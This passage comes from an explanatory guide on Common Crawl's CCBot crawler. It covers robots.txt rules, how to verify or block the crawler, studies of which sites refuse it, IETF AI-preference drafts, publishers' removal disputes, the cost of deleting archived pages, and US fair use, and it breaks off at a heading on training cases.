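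The software developer Willison sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia when the dumps exist, but crawling has continued. In April 2025 Birgit Mueller of Wikimedia wrote, in the discussion under Mueller and colleagues' article, that her team still saw bots scraping content already available in the dumps or the paid feed. She attributed this to scrapers collecting from many sites and preferring one tool that works on all of them to a special method for Wikimedia.

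HaeB, a contributor to Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, thought Wikimedia was partly to blame. The growth in bandwidth came from media files, but nobody had published a dump of those for more than a decade, so companies had no approved way to download the images in bulk. Mueller agreed that image dumps could help developers and researchers but doubted that they would satisfy companies.

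Wikimedia tightened its policy for robots that month. It now advises operators to consider dumps before making live requests and limits media downloads to two at a time and 25 megabits a second. At that speed, a client could copy 270 GB a day, so copying all 144 million files on Commons would take about a year and a half if they averaged only 1 MB each.

Wikimedia hasn't published figures that show whether the dumps or the paid feed reduced scraping, and nobody knows how much scraping there would be without them. Scraping didn't stop, since the foundation was still reporting millions of unauthorised requests from OpenAI's agents in October 2026. If a free and complete copy from the site itself doesn't keep crawlers away, a partial copy from someone else probably won't on its own.

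Unlike the dumps, Common Crawl offers tens of millions of sites in a single format, so a developer needs only one tool for all of them, which Mueller believes is what scrapers want. It may therefore help the many ordinary sites that will never publish a dump more than it helps Wikipedia.

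## Deciding whether to let CCBot in

CCBot accounts for so little crawler traffic that blocking it saves most sites almost no bandwidth. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether the owner wants copies of the site's pages in a public archive that anyone can download. The owner can let CCBot in, slow it down, disallow some or all of the site in robots.txt, or set the server to refuse its requests.

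### Writing the rules

An owner who wants to admit CCBot doesn't have to do anything. Under the robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, a missing file counts as permission. Adding a `Sitemap:` line to robots.txt with the full address of the site's sitemap helps CCBot find pages, but the archive may still not include them, since CCBot collects only a sample.

Admitting CCBot helps linguists and small developers as well as the largest AI companies, and the owner can't choose among them.

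To slow CCBot down, an owner can set a longer wait between requests, in seconds:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Crawl-delay: 30
```

With a 30-second wait between requests, CCBot can send at most 2,880 requests a day, or about 40,000 in a two-week crawl. The example in Common Crawl's FAQ uses 2 seconds, which is shorter than the five-second minimum Nagel gave in 2023, so copying it probably wouldn't slow the crawler. A longer wait mostly benefits large sites whose pages take a lot of server work to generate, and it doesn't affect who can use the archived copies.

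An owner can also close parts of a site:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /members/
Disallow: /compare/
```

This keeps CCBot away from every address that begins with either path. It is useful for articles whose paywall works only if the browser runs scripts, because CCBot may otherwise collect them in full. It also suits pages that the server builds on request, such as comparisons between versions of a file.

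A site can also let CCBot fetch only its press releases by putting `Disallow: /` and `Allow: /press/` together under CCBot's name in robots.txt, because the longer matching rule applies.

It is easy to make a mistake when adding rules for a single crawler. Suppose a site's file looks like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: CCBot
Crawl-delay: 30
```

A crawler that finds a group of rules under its own name ignores the general group under the asterisk, so by adding the delay, the owner has opened the drafts to CCBot. The owner may not expect this, because the asterisk stands for all crawlers. To close the drafts again, the owner would have to repeat the `Disallow: /drafts/` line under CCBot's name.

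Each host needs its own robots.txt file, so rules on www.example.org don't cover blog.example.org. The file also has to be plain text. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read 496 files from start-up companies' sites and found that 11 were ordinary web pages, which contain no rules and so admit every crawler.

A site owner can block CCBot from the whole site by adding the lines `User-agent: CCBot` and `Disallow: /` to robots.txt. Common Crawl then stops collecting the site's pages, although CCBot still checks robots.txt for changes from time to time. Copies in earlier snapshots stay there unless the owner gets them removed through a separate process, and they also remain in any dataset that developers have already made from them.

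The rule also applies only to CCBot, so an owner who wants to keep pages out of AI training has to refuse the AI companies' crawlers too. Refusing only those crawlers isn't enough either, because the companies can still get the pages from Common Crawl.

### Telling CCBot from an impostor

Any program can call itself CCBot, and Common Crawl's *CCBot* page warns that some do. A site owner whose logs show "CCBot" ignoring robots.txt or sending hundreds of requests a minute should check where the requests come from before blaming Common Crawl.

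The check uses DNS, the system that links names to internet addresses. The owner looks up the name for the address in the log, then looks up the address for that name. The `host` command, available on most Mac and Linux computers, can do both. For example, running `host` on 18.97.14.84 returns the name `18-97-14-84.crawl.commoncrawl.org`, and running it on that name returns the original address.

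The request is genuine if the name ends in `crawl.commoncrawl.org` and the second lookup returns the original address. The second lookup is needed because whoever controls an internet address can give it any name, including one of Common Crawl's, but only Common Crawl can decide which addresses the names in its domain lead to.

This test fails for requests over IPv6, the newer address system, because Common Crawl's IPv6 addresses have no names attached. For those, the owner has to compare the address with the published range, `2600:1f28:365:80b0::/60`. Common Crawl also publishes its older-style IPv4 addresses. There were 21 of them in the list dated November 2024:

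- 18.97.9.168 to 18.97.9.175
- 18.97.14.80 to 18.97.14.91
- 98.85.178.216

Firewalls can read CCBot's current IP addresses from `ccbot.json`, which is better than using a copied list because the addresses may change.

In a draft set of good practices, Illyes et al. (2025) advise crawler operators to publish their IP addresses, obey robots.txt, slow down when a server returns errors and stay out of paywalled pages. CCBot's published rules match most of this advice. Crawlers that follow it are also the easiest to block.

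### Refusing requests at the server or network

A server, firewall or content delivery network can reject a request before sending any page. The rule can match the name "CCBot", which also blocks other crawlers that use that name, or Common Crawl's IP addresses, which blocks only the real crawler.

CCBot obeys robots.txt, so a network block adds little protection against it. Network blocks are more useful against crawlers that ignore the file. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes a local newsroom in California that turned to network blocks for this reason. For CCBot, the most useful network rule may be one that rejects requests using its name from any address not on Common Crawl's list. This blocks impostors and leaves robots.txt to control the real crawler.

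Owners who want to admit CCBot should also check their network settings, because a service may be blocking it. Cloudflare writes part of robots.txt for some of its customers, and a rule there may be a default that the owner never considered. Mehri and colleagues found Cloudflare's markers in only one of the 496 start-up robots.txt files, but they couldn't see network blocks that weren't listed in robots.txt. In its account of an internet standards workshop on AI crawling, Common Crawl complains that companies selling bot defences sometimes block archive crawlers such as its own.

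Whether a blocking service stops CCBot depends on how it classifies the crawler, and there is no agreed category. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) lists CCBot as a search engine crawler, alongside Googlebot. Mehri and colleagues list it as an AI training crawler, alongside OpenAI's GPTBot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) includes it in a list of 63 AI crawlers, compiled partly from Cloudflare's labels and two public catalogues of AI crawlers, but notes that no AI company runs it. An owner who turns on a setting that blocks "AI bots" would therefore need to check whether the setting's list includes CCBot.

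Networks can also charge crawlers for access. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* describes AI companies' scraping as increasingly blocked and metered. Common Crawl would find it hard to pay because it gives its copies away. If every site charged a tenth of a cent per page, a monthly snapshot of 2.2 billion pages would cost $2.2 million. An AI company could pay that rate for just the pages it most wanted, so widespread charging would hurt the free archive more than the companies whose scraping prompted the charges.

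### Who refuses CCBot

Three studies give rates for different kinds of site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched robots.txt from the million sites that Chrome users visited most. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets for accuracy and political bias. Mehri and colleagues randomly sampled business software and finance companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and got usable answers from 569 sites.

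| Sites | Date | Share refusing CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| Million most visited | August–September 2025 | 9.5% |
| Reputable news | May 2025 | 48.3% |
| Misinformation | May 2025 | 3.1% |
| Start-ups | October 2026 | 2.3% |

The start-up figure is the most generous count, since Mehri and colleagues included any site that closed even one of six common paths.

Popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2 percent of the top thousand sites refused GPTBot, compared with 13.4 percent of the top 100,000. Among news outlets, 55.4 percent of those rated high for factual reporting refused it, but only 3.7 percent of those rated low did.

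The difference probably comes largely from what each kind of site sells. Newspapers sell their articles, and some license them to one AI company while refusing the others. The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers but not its competitors'. A software start-up publishes pages so that people will find its product. Ninety-eight of the start-ups' files had rules that named GPTBot, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the tested pages. Mehri and colleagues work for a company that measures how often businesses appear in AI answers, and they didn't test whether admitting crawlers makes a site appear more often.

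News sites began refusing CCBot soon after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked the change using copies of robots.txt in the Internet Archive. In September 2023, 16.3 percent of reputable news sites refused GPTBot and 4.8 percent refused CCBot. At least 70 percent of the sites that refused GPTBot therefore still admitted CCBot, whose archive had supplied most of GPT-3's training mix. By January 2024, the share refusing CCBot had reached 32.8 percent. When a reputable news site named an AI crawler in its rules, it closed the whole site to that crawler 98 percent of the time, although it could have closed only part.

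These figures record what site owners asked for, and none of the three studies tested whether crawlers complied. That matters less for CCBot than for most crawlers, because two studies cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that it obeyed robots.txt. The figures can still undercount refusals, because they leave out blocks at the server or network.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested how common such blocks were by requesting each site's home page under an ordinary name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About a quarter of the sites in both groups refused ClaudeBot. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both crawlers, only one had matching rules in robots.txt. Hosting companies or network services may be responsible for many of these refusals. The researchers didn't test CCBot, so their results don't show how many sites block it without a rule in robots.txt.

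### How refusals change the mix of text

Reputable news sites refuse CCBot about 15 times as often as misinformation sites do, so the sites that still admit it are less reliable as a group. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found working robots.txt files on 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites, so misinformation sites were 13 percent of the total. If the May 2025 rates held for all of them, about 1,640 reputable sites and 480 misinformation sites would still admit CCBot, and the misinformation share would rise to 23 percent. This rough calculation counts sites, not pages, and the lists don't cover all news sites, so it illustrates the direction of the change better than its size.

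Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared text from 2020 and 2025 in Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset. The share from outlets with high ratings for factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent, while the share from what they call hyperpartisan sites rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent.

The second result is harder to interpret. The researchers count a site as hyperpartisan if the Twitter users who shared it belonged mostly to one US party. The word pairs most typical of these sites included "student" and "Yale" on the left and "Jesus" and "God" on the right, which suggests that the category includes universities and churches as well as political outlets. The paper also reports much larger increases, of 43.5 percent for right-leaning sites and 54.6 percent for left-leaning ones, when it compares the periods before and after 2023. Common Crawl changed how many pages it took from each site during these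 years, so refusals may explain only part of the shift, and the researchers don't claim that refusals caused it.

Educational text has so far held up better. The researchers also sampled FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb, and found that more than 20 percent of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to CCBot by August 2025. The share of FineWeb that qualified as educational still rose slightly, from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. Newly collected pages seem to have made up for the loss, at least by the standard of the classifier that selects educational text.

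Developers can also use older snapshots, which still hold pages from sites that now refuse CCBot, so the loss mostly affects recent text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers measure which kinds of site refuse crawlers and adjust their samples accordingly. For example, a developer could take more pages from the reliable news sites that remain, though that can't replace reporting that appears only on sites that refuse.

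### Preferences about how people use the copies

Rules in robots.txt control whether a crawler may fetch a page, but not what anyone does with the copy. A site owner who would welcome linguists but not AI companies has no standard way to say so. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group in January 2025 to create one.

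The latest draft found is Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, from August. An owner who accepts search engines but not AI training would write:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

The `train-ai` label covers using a page to adjust a model that generates content, which would include pretraining a chatbot but not training a spam filter. The `search` label covers services that direct people to the original page with a link and short excerpts, but not summaries. If an owner leaves a label out, the preference is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify how to treat it. If two statements about the same page conflict, the stricter one applies. Whoever receives the preference decides whether to follow it, and any legal duty to do so comes from outside the draft.

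The group had planned to finish by September 2025. According to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), several participants then objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a rule against "AI" could be as unhelpful as a rule against a particular programming language. The group switched to labels for purposes, including one for AI-generated output. IETF minutes show that by March 2026 it had removed many disputed terms, and the August draft has no output label. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for proposing the standard, but the August draft still carried a warning that it didn't have the group's consensus. The draft expires on 20 February 2027 unless the group replaces it.

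Common Crawl has taken part in this work. Thom Vaughan of Common Crawl introduced himself in the chat at a June 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025). Common Crawl has also blogged about how widely sites use different opt-out methods.

A standard like this could let an owner admit CCBot and still object to training. Common Crawl's archive could already hold the preference. If a site sent it in a page's HTTP headers, CCBot would store it in the page's WARC record. If the site put it in robots.txt, it would be in the separate files that Common Crawl keeps for those. But the plain-text WET files and most derived datasets contain neither the headers nor robots.txt, so developers who start from them would have to look up the preference for each page, and could choose not to.

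The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objected to the AIPREF proposals in June 2026. It fears that courts or governments in some places could make the preferences binding, giving site owners a veto over research, journalism, archiving and tools for disabled people. The current draft partly addresses this by dropping the output label, so the preferences no longer cover most summarising and translation. Owners could still refuse search, however, and the draft allows the AIPREF group to add more labels later.

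The EFF is more worried about a second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, which is working on cryptographic proof of a crawler's identity. Such proof would identify crawlers more reliably than the DNS check. The EFF fears that sites could then admit only crawlers on an approved list and charge for a place on it. Researchers and small archives might not be able to pay. Sites can already identify CCBot by its published addresses, so the new system would barely change how easily owners can block it. The system could matter much more if sites began to refuse every crawler they hadn't approved.

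### News sites that refuse the Internet Archive

Publishers have also begun to refuse archives that people mainly use for reading old pages. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, found 382 news sites whose robots.txt disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. Of these, 342 were local US outlets, many of them owned by large chains such as USA Today Co. and McClatchy. In January the count had been 241.

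Some of that increase comes from the method. Deck and Tameez began with a database of 1,167 news sites, then checked more sites themselves and added crawler names to their search. Some refusals may also have no effect, because Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told them that the Wayback Machine doesn't use one of the crawler names on the list.

The publishers mainly fear that AI companies refused by a newspaper will get its articles from the Internet Archive instead. Robert Hahn of the Guardian, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, worried most about the Archive's API, which lets programs request data directly. He said AI businesses want "readily available, structured databases of content", and considered the Wayback Machine's ordinary pages less risky. The Financial Times refuses any bot that tries to copy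 its paywalled articles, whether it belongs to OpenAI or the Internet Archive. The designer Nick Heer, quoted in a Nieman Lab newsletter, says publishers feel they have to refuse the archive itself because the rules in their robots.txt don't apply to the copies on an archive's site.

No publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had taken its articles from the Wayback Machine. Graham says the Archive limits bulk downloads and works with companies such as Cloudflare to watch for bots. The Archive's terms allow use of its collections only for scholarship and research.

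Blocking the Internet Archive hurts people who need old news. More than 200 journalists signed a petition asking publishers to let the Archive keep their work. One signer, B.J. Mendelson, edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news and depends on archived articles from papers that have closed. Fortune (2026) adds that an outside copy lets readers see when an outlet has changed a story after publishing it, which the outlet's own archive may not show. Publishers can keep better archives of their own. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that the Internet Archive is helping to train 300 newsrooms to do so by the end of 2027.

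Publishers have stronger grounds for refusing Common Crawl than for refusing the Internet Archive. Common Crawl offers its files for bulk download by design, and AI developers have openly trained on them for years. Refusing CCBot therefore closes a route that AI companies are known to use, whereas their use of the Wayback Machine is so far only suspected. But refusing either archive also shuts out researchers, some of whom have used the archives to study the refusals themselves. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took their robots.txt histories from Common Crawl, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took theirs from the Internet Archive.

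## Checking what the archive holds and having pages removed

A publisher that wants its older articles removed from Common Crawl's earlier snapshots should check what the archive holds before requesting removal, because Common Crawl may respond by taking the site out of its search tools but leaving the pages in the files.

### Looking up a whole site

The URL index can list every capture of a site. An asterisk in front of the domain name extends the search to all its subdomains:

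```
index.commoncrawl.org/CC-MAIN-2025-47-index?url=*.example.org&output=json
```

Entering this in a browser returns one line for each capture in the November 2025 snapshot, with the page's address, the date and the capture's position in the files. Even little-known sites turn up. JURN, a search tool for academic journals, ran similar queries on some obscure journal sites in a 2015 snapshot and concluded that Common Crawl visits a wide range of addresses.

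Covering the whole archive this way takes more than 100 queries, one for each snapshot. The table version of the index can cover every snapshot with a single query in Athena:

```
SELECT crawl,
       COUNT(*) AS captures,
       COUNT(DISTINCT warc_filename) AS files
FROM ccindex
WHERE url_host_registered_domain = 'example.org'
  AND subset = 'warc'
GROUP BY crawl
ORDER BY crawl
```

This gives the number of captures in each snapshot and the number of different WARC files that hold them. The last condition leaves out robots.txt files and error pages.

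Adding up the captures overstates how many pages the archive holds, since CCBot may have collected the same article ten times. Counting only the latest snapshot understates the number, because the crawler seldom returns to pages that don't change. Common Crawl explained in July 2026 that its crawl database has a better figure, the number of a site's pages it considers fresh enough not to fetch again. Its regular datasets don't include that figure, but a public test version of its Host Index does.

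The publisher should save the full list of captures, including the file names, offsets and lengths, before contacting Common Crawl.

### When the index finds nothing

An empty result may mean that CCBot didn't visit the site for that snapshot, or that Common Crawl has hidden the site. Common Crawl wrote in November 2025 that when a publisher asks for removal, it keeps the pages out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. It added that a "no captures" result reflects "how indices are generated, not what is stored internally". Pages already collected stay in the WARC files.

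Anyone who saved a page's position in the archive before its listing was removed can still download the page with a range request. A publisher can therefore check a removal by requesting the same bytes after Common Crawl reports that it has finished. If they still contain the article, Common Crawl has removed only the listing.

Without saved positions, someone checking the archive would have to search the files themselves, and the plain-text files alone come to about 6 TiB for a recent snapshot. Older copies of the index would help, and other people may have downloaded them before Common Crawl hid the site.

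### How subscriber-only text gets in

Many paywalls work in the reader's browser. The server sends everyone the whole article, along with a script that checks whether the reader subscribes and, if not, covers or deletes most of the text. CCBot saves what the server sent and doesn't appear to run scripts, so the archived copy contains the full article.

This design is convenient for publishers because the server can send every visitor the same page, which makes the page easy to cache. Alternatively, the server can check for a subscription and send non-subscribers only the opening paragraphs. CCBot doesn't log in, so it would get only those paragraphs from such a site.

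Metered paywalls, which allow a few free articles a month, can fail to block CCBot for another reason. They often use a cookie to count the articles a visitor has read. CCBot doesn't send cookies, so each of its requests can look like a new reader's first visit.

A publisher can get a good idea of what CCBot receives by logging out and viewing the source code of one of its articles. If the full text is there, the server is probably sending it to crawlers too, unless it treats them differently from browsers.

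In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, an investigation for The Atlantic, Reisner (2025) accused Common Crawl of supplying AI companies with paywalled journalism. PPC Land, reporting on the investigation, wrote that the archive holds millions of such articles and that the crawler circumvents paywalls.

Common Crawl replied that it doesn't go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any method designed to evade access restrictions. Common Crawl uses "behind a paywall" to mean that the server won't send the page without a login or some trick, while publishers mean that a reader without a subscription can't see the article on the screen. If the server sends the full article and a script then hides it, the article is behind the paywall only in the publishers' sense.

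Common Crawl's description of its crawler's behaviour is therefore compatible with Reisner's finding. But the same reply ends with a broader claim, "We do not scrape paywalled material", which is hard to defend. Common Crawl's chief technology officer has acknowledged that CCBot can't recognise a script-based paywall, so it can't avoid collecting pages that use one.

### Requests and replies since 2023

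The New York Times was among the first publishers to ask for removal. It made the request in connection with the copyright lawsuit it filed against OpenAI at the end of 2023. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Common Crawl agreed to remove Times content from its archives.

The Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for Danish media companies and other rights holders, wrote to Common Crawl in 2024. According to Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content* (2024), by September Common Crawl had stopped copying the sites of several Danish media companies and had agreed to review its existing datasets to remove their articles. According to PPC Land's account of The Atlantic's reporting, that work was only about half finished about six months after the request.

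On 4 November 2025, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN, acting for several news publishers, announced that Common Crawl was removing more than two million articles from its database, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. In its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), BREIN wrote that Common Crawl had made two million newspaper articles *ontoegankelijk*, or inaccessible. That is close to how Common Crawl describes hiding pages from its index, so the articles may still be in its files.

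BREIN also reports that Common Crawl promised to respect robots.txt from then on. Common Crawl says it has done so for more than a decade.

The Atlantic published Reisner's investigation on the same day as BREIN's announcement. Reisner checked whether Common Crawl had removed articles and found that those from the New York Times and the Danish publishers were still available. He also found that no content file had changed since 2016. If so, the half-finished Danish removal can't have involved deleting articles from the files. He also complained that the index's search page showed "no captures" for publishers whose articles the archive still held. He concluded that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers.

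Common Crawl called that accusation false the same day. It wrote that it had responded to every request, including those from the Times and the Danish group, and made the requested changes "to the extent technically possible". It said nobody there had ever claimed the work was instantaneous or complete. It didn't dispute that the articles were still in the files, and explained why it wouldn't edit those files.

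The remaining disagreement is over what Common Crawl told publishers. A publisher that asks for "removal" and is told it is half complete will naturally assume that half its articles are gone. Common Crawl may have meant removal from the index. Its November post explains this clearly, but many publishers had made their requests long before.

The Times and the Danish group had at least received an answer. The News Media Alliance, a US publishers' association, wrote to Common Crawl on 29 April 2026 that some of its members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, "to no avail" (*Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*). It asked Common Crawl to remove publishers' content swiftly on request, announce this policy on its website and prohibit the use of its archive for AI.

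The Alliance also pointed out that Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any crawled content at any time and for any reason. Common Crawl therefore can't argue that its own rules prevent removal, although the terms don't make the technical work any easier.

The letter came with a list of domains to exclude. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports 20 publishers in the group, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. By 9 June, Tobitt had found more than 900 news sites on Common Crawl's opt-out registry under the Alliance's name. Common Crawl appears to have granted this request, which was the easiest in the letter to fulfil.

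In June 2026, Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter demanding that it stop collecting material from the association's members and remove what it held. In a passage Tobitt quotes, the association alleged that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed that it was complying, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it from doing so. The association's lawyers were considering whether such statements were grounds for legal action.

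That allegation conflicts with Common Crawl's claim that it was always open about how incomplete the work was. The emails between Common Crawl and the publishers would show who is right. Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, declined to comment on the letter. The previous November, he told Reisner that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there.

In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) told Common Crawl's mailing list on 7 June that the organisation was still refining its opt-out registry and contributing to standards for expressing preferences about AI. He did not mention either association's letter. No headline on Common Crawl's blog from then until the November 2026 crawl refers to the letters or to removing old pages.

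### Why deleting pages is expensive

Common Crawl has a practical reason for being reluctant to edit its files. A publisher's pages make up a tiny share of a snapshot, but they may be spread across a large share of its files.

Suppose a snapshot has F files and a publisher wants m pages removed. If each page is equally likely to be in any file, the chance that a particular file misses one of the pages is 1 − 1/F. The chance that it misses all of them is (1 − 1/F)^m, which is very close to e^(−m/F) when F is large. The share of files that contain at least one of the pages is therefore

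1 − e^(−m/F)

For a snapshot's 100,000 WARC files, the formula gives these shares.

| Pages to remove | Share of files affected |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 500,000 | over 99% |

At the November 2026 averages, 100,000 pages take up about 4.4 GB. Removing them would mean replacing about 63,000 files totaling 61 TB.

A full removal has to cover older snapshots as well. Suppose BREIN's two million articles were two million captures, scattered evenly over 100 snapshots of today's size. Each snapshot would hold 20,000 of them in about 18 percent of its files. Across the archive, Common Crawl would have to replace about 1.8 million files, or 1.75 petabytes, to remove 88 GB of pages.

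These figures depend on the pages being evenly spread across the files, which they may not be. CCBot's software gives all of a host's pages in one segment to a single task out of 40. If each task wrote its own share of the segment's 1,000 files, one host's pages could lie in at most 25 files per segment, or 2,500 in the whole snapshot. Removing 100,000 pages from that host would then affect 2.5 percent of the files instead of 63 percent. The query above counts the files that actually hold a site's captures. A publisher could include that number in its request to show how strong Common Crawl's argument about cost is in that case.

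The work also depends on how Common Crawl removes a page.

| Method | What Common Crawl has to change | What remains of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Hide it | The index | Everything in the files |
| Overwrite it | Each affected file | Filler of the same length |
| Delete it | Each affected file and the index | Nothing |

Deleting a record moves every later record in its file. Under the even-spread assumption, deleting 100,000 pages would therefore move about 37 percent of the snapshot's records, or roughly 800 million pages, and make their index entries wrong. Because the index sorts captures by web address, the errors would be scattered throughout it, and Common Crawl would have to rebuild it.

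Overwriting avoids this problem, and the filler could include a short notice such as "removed at the owner's request". The overwritten page would no longer match its checksum in the index, but that would affect only people looking for that page.

Overwriting a record doesn't reduce the number of files that Common Crawl has to replace, because Amazon's S3 stores each file as a unit, and changing one record means creating a new version of the whole file. Common Crawl also has to replace the matching WAT and WET files. The index doesn't cover these, so a program would have to read through each one to find the record.

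Removal requests are very expensive to handle one at a time, but much cheaper to handle together. Removing one publisher's 500,000 pages already means rewriting nearly every file in a snapshot, so removing another publisher's pages in the same pass adds almost no files. Common Crawl could collect requests for a year and rewrite each affected snapshot once. It could also split the work among many rented computers, so the obstacle is money and staff time rather than the WARC format. That may still be a serious obstacle for an organisation with about 18 employees.

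### What the opt-out registry does

Common Crawl has published an opt-out registry since September 2025. It described the registry as the full list of legal opt-out requests it had received, and said it published the list because many users of the archive didn't know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry includes the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, Reuters and Le Monde. Publishers can send a request to `info@commoncrawl.org`.

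Common Crawl has committed to honouring "legitimate opt-out requests", so a listed site should not appear in future crawls. This changes little for a site that already disallows CCBot in robots.txt. The announcement includes no promise to delete older copies.

People who download the archive don't have to leave out the sites listed in the registry, though doing so would be fairly simple because each record includes the page's address. The News Media Alliance complained that they may not even notice the list, since the link to it is one of 27 at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page. The Alliance also said that readers are told only that the owners asked to be excluded from crawls, not that anyone should avoid using their older pages. It wanted a clear warning, backed by terms of use that prohibit AI uses and by a threat to cut off users who break them.

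Common Crawl told users in an older FAQ that they had to respect the terms of use of the sites in the archive. In its current FAQ, it stresses that it applies "as few restrictions as possible".

A registry entry also covers only the domains that the publisher lists. The BBC asked the Alliance to submit five, including `bbci.co.uk`, and USA Today's entry includes well over a hundred local newspapers. Old domains matter as much as current ones, because the archive goes back to 2008. Copies of an article on other sites, whether those sites bought the right to reprint it or stole it, remain in the archive under those sites' names.

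### Copies beyond Common Crawl's control

Even if Common Crawl deleted every copy of an article from its own files, people who had already downloaded the archive would still have their copies. Common Crawl can't delete those copies, and because anyone can download the files without an account, it doesn't know everyone who has them.

Derived datasets are a larger problem because many developers use them instead of the original archive. The Rights Alliance found that people had downloaded Google's C4 dataset from Hugging Face almost 200,000 times in July and August 2024. C4 dates from 2019, so removing Danish articles from Common Crawl five years later didn't affect it. The Alliance therefore kept looking for Danish articles in other training datasets.

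A publisher who wants an article removed from a derived dataset has to ask whoever publishes that dataset. BREIN did this for Dutch material from sources other than Common Crawl. It first had the largest Dutch-language training dataset, which contained text from tens of thousands of books and millions of lines from news sites, taken offline. In January 2025 it did the same with GEITje-7B, a Dutch language model trained on that dataset, and soon afterwards with a second model. In each case BREIN could identify and contact the publisher. This doesn't work for someone who downloaded a copy earlier and kept it on a private server, and a company that trained a model on the text may never have disclosed that it did.

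## Judging whether the copying, the sharing and the training are lawful

Common Crawl doesn't own the pages in its archive. Their authors or publishers hold the copyright, which gives them the right to decide who may copy the pages and distribute the copies. A newspaper article can go through four acts that might need their permission:

1. Common Crawl copies the article into its archive.
2. Common Crawl lets anyone download that copy.
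3. A developer copies the article again while preparing training text and training a model.
4. The model repeats part of the article in an answer.

A court could rule differently on the copying, the sharing and the training. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the US Supreme Court explained that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. No court appears to have ruled on copying or sharing as Common Crawl does them, and most AI lawsuits concern training.

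### Applying fair use to each act

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original
- the nature of the work, since creative writing gets more protection than factual writing
- how much of the work the copier took
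- the effect on the market for the work

The table gives a likely reading of each factor for a news article.

| Factor | Copying it into the archive | Letting anyone download it | Training a model on it | Repeating it in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours the archive, a nonprofit that copies for analysis | Disputed, since the text stays the same | Favours the developer, unless the model does the article's job | Against the developer if the answer replaces the article |
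| Nature | News is factual, which helps the copier a little | Same | Same | Same |
| Amount | Whole page, which analysis needs | Whole page, open to the public | Whole page, but the public sees little of it | Depends on how much the model repeats |
| Market | Little harm while the copy stays private | Could replace a paid licence | The main dispute | Serious harm if readers skip the original |

Copying pages into the archive has the best support in earlier cases. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal judge in Nevada found that Google's stored copies of web pages were fair use. The judge also found that the author who sued had given Google an implied licence, because he knew a standard tag would keep his pages out and chose not to add it. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of whole books for a search service that showed readers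 only short snippets.

Sharing the copies is harder to defend. Google won the book case partly because it kept the full scans to itself, whereas Common Crawl publishes every page it stores. In 2024 the same appeals court ruled against the Internet Archive, another nonprofit, which had lent out complete scans of printed books for free. The court found that the scans served the same purpose as the books.

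For a company that buys licences to train on news, a free download from Common Crawl is a direct substitute, because the company wants bulk text that a program can process. Common Crawl could answer that hardly anyone reads the news by unpacking WARC files, but that argument only covers human readers.

A more helpful precedent for Common Crawl is *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided in April 2026. ASTM writes technical standards that some governments make part of their building codes, and UpCodes put those standards online word for word. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the court found this was probably fair use because UpCodes was publishing "only what the law is" and ASTM hadn't proved it lost business. Newspaper articles aren't law, though, and publishers that already sell training licences have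 better evidence of loss.

The answer may also vary from page to page. A café earns nothing from licensing its page of opening hours, so a court could find it fair to share that page but not a newspaper's.

### What US judges have decided about training

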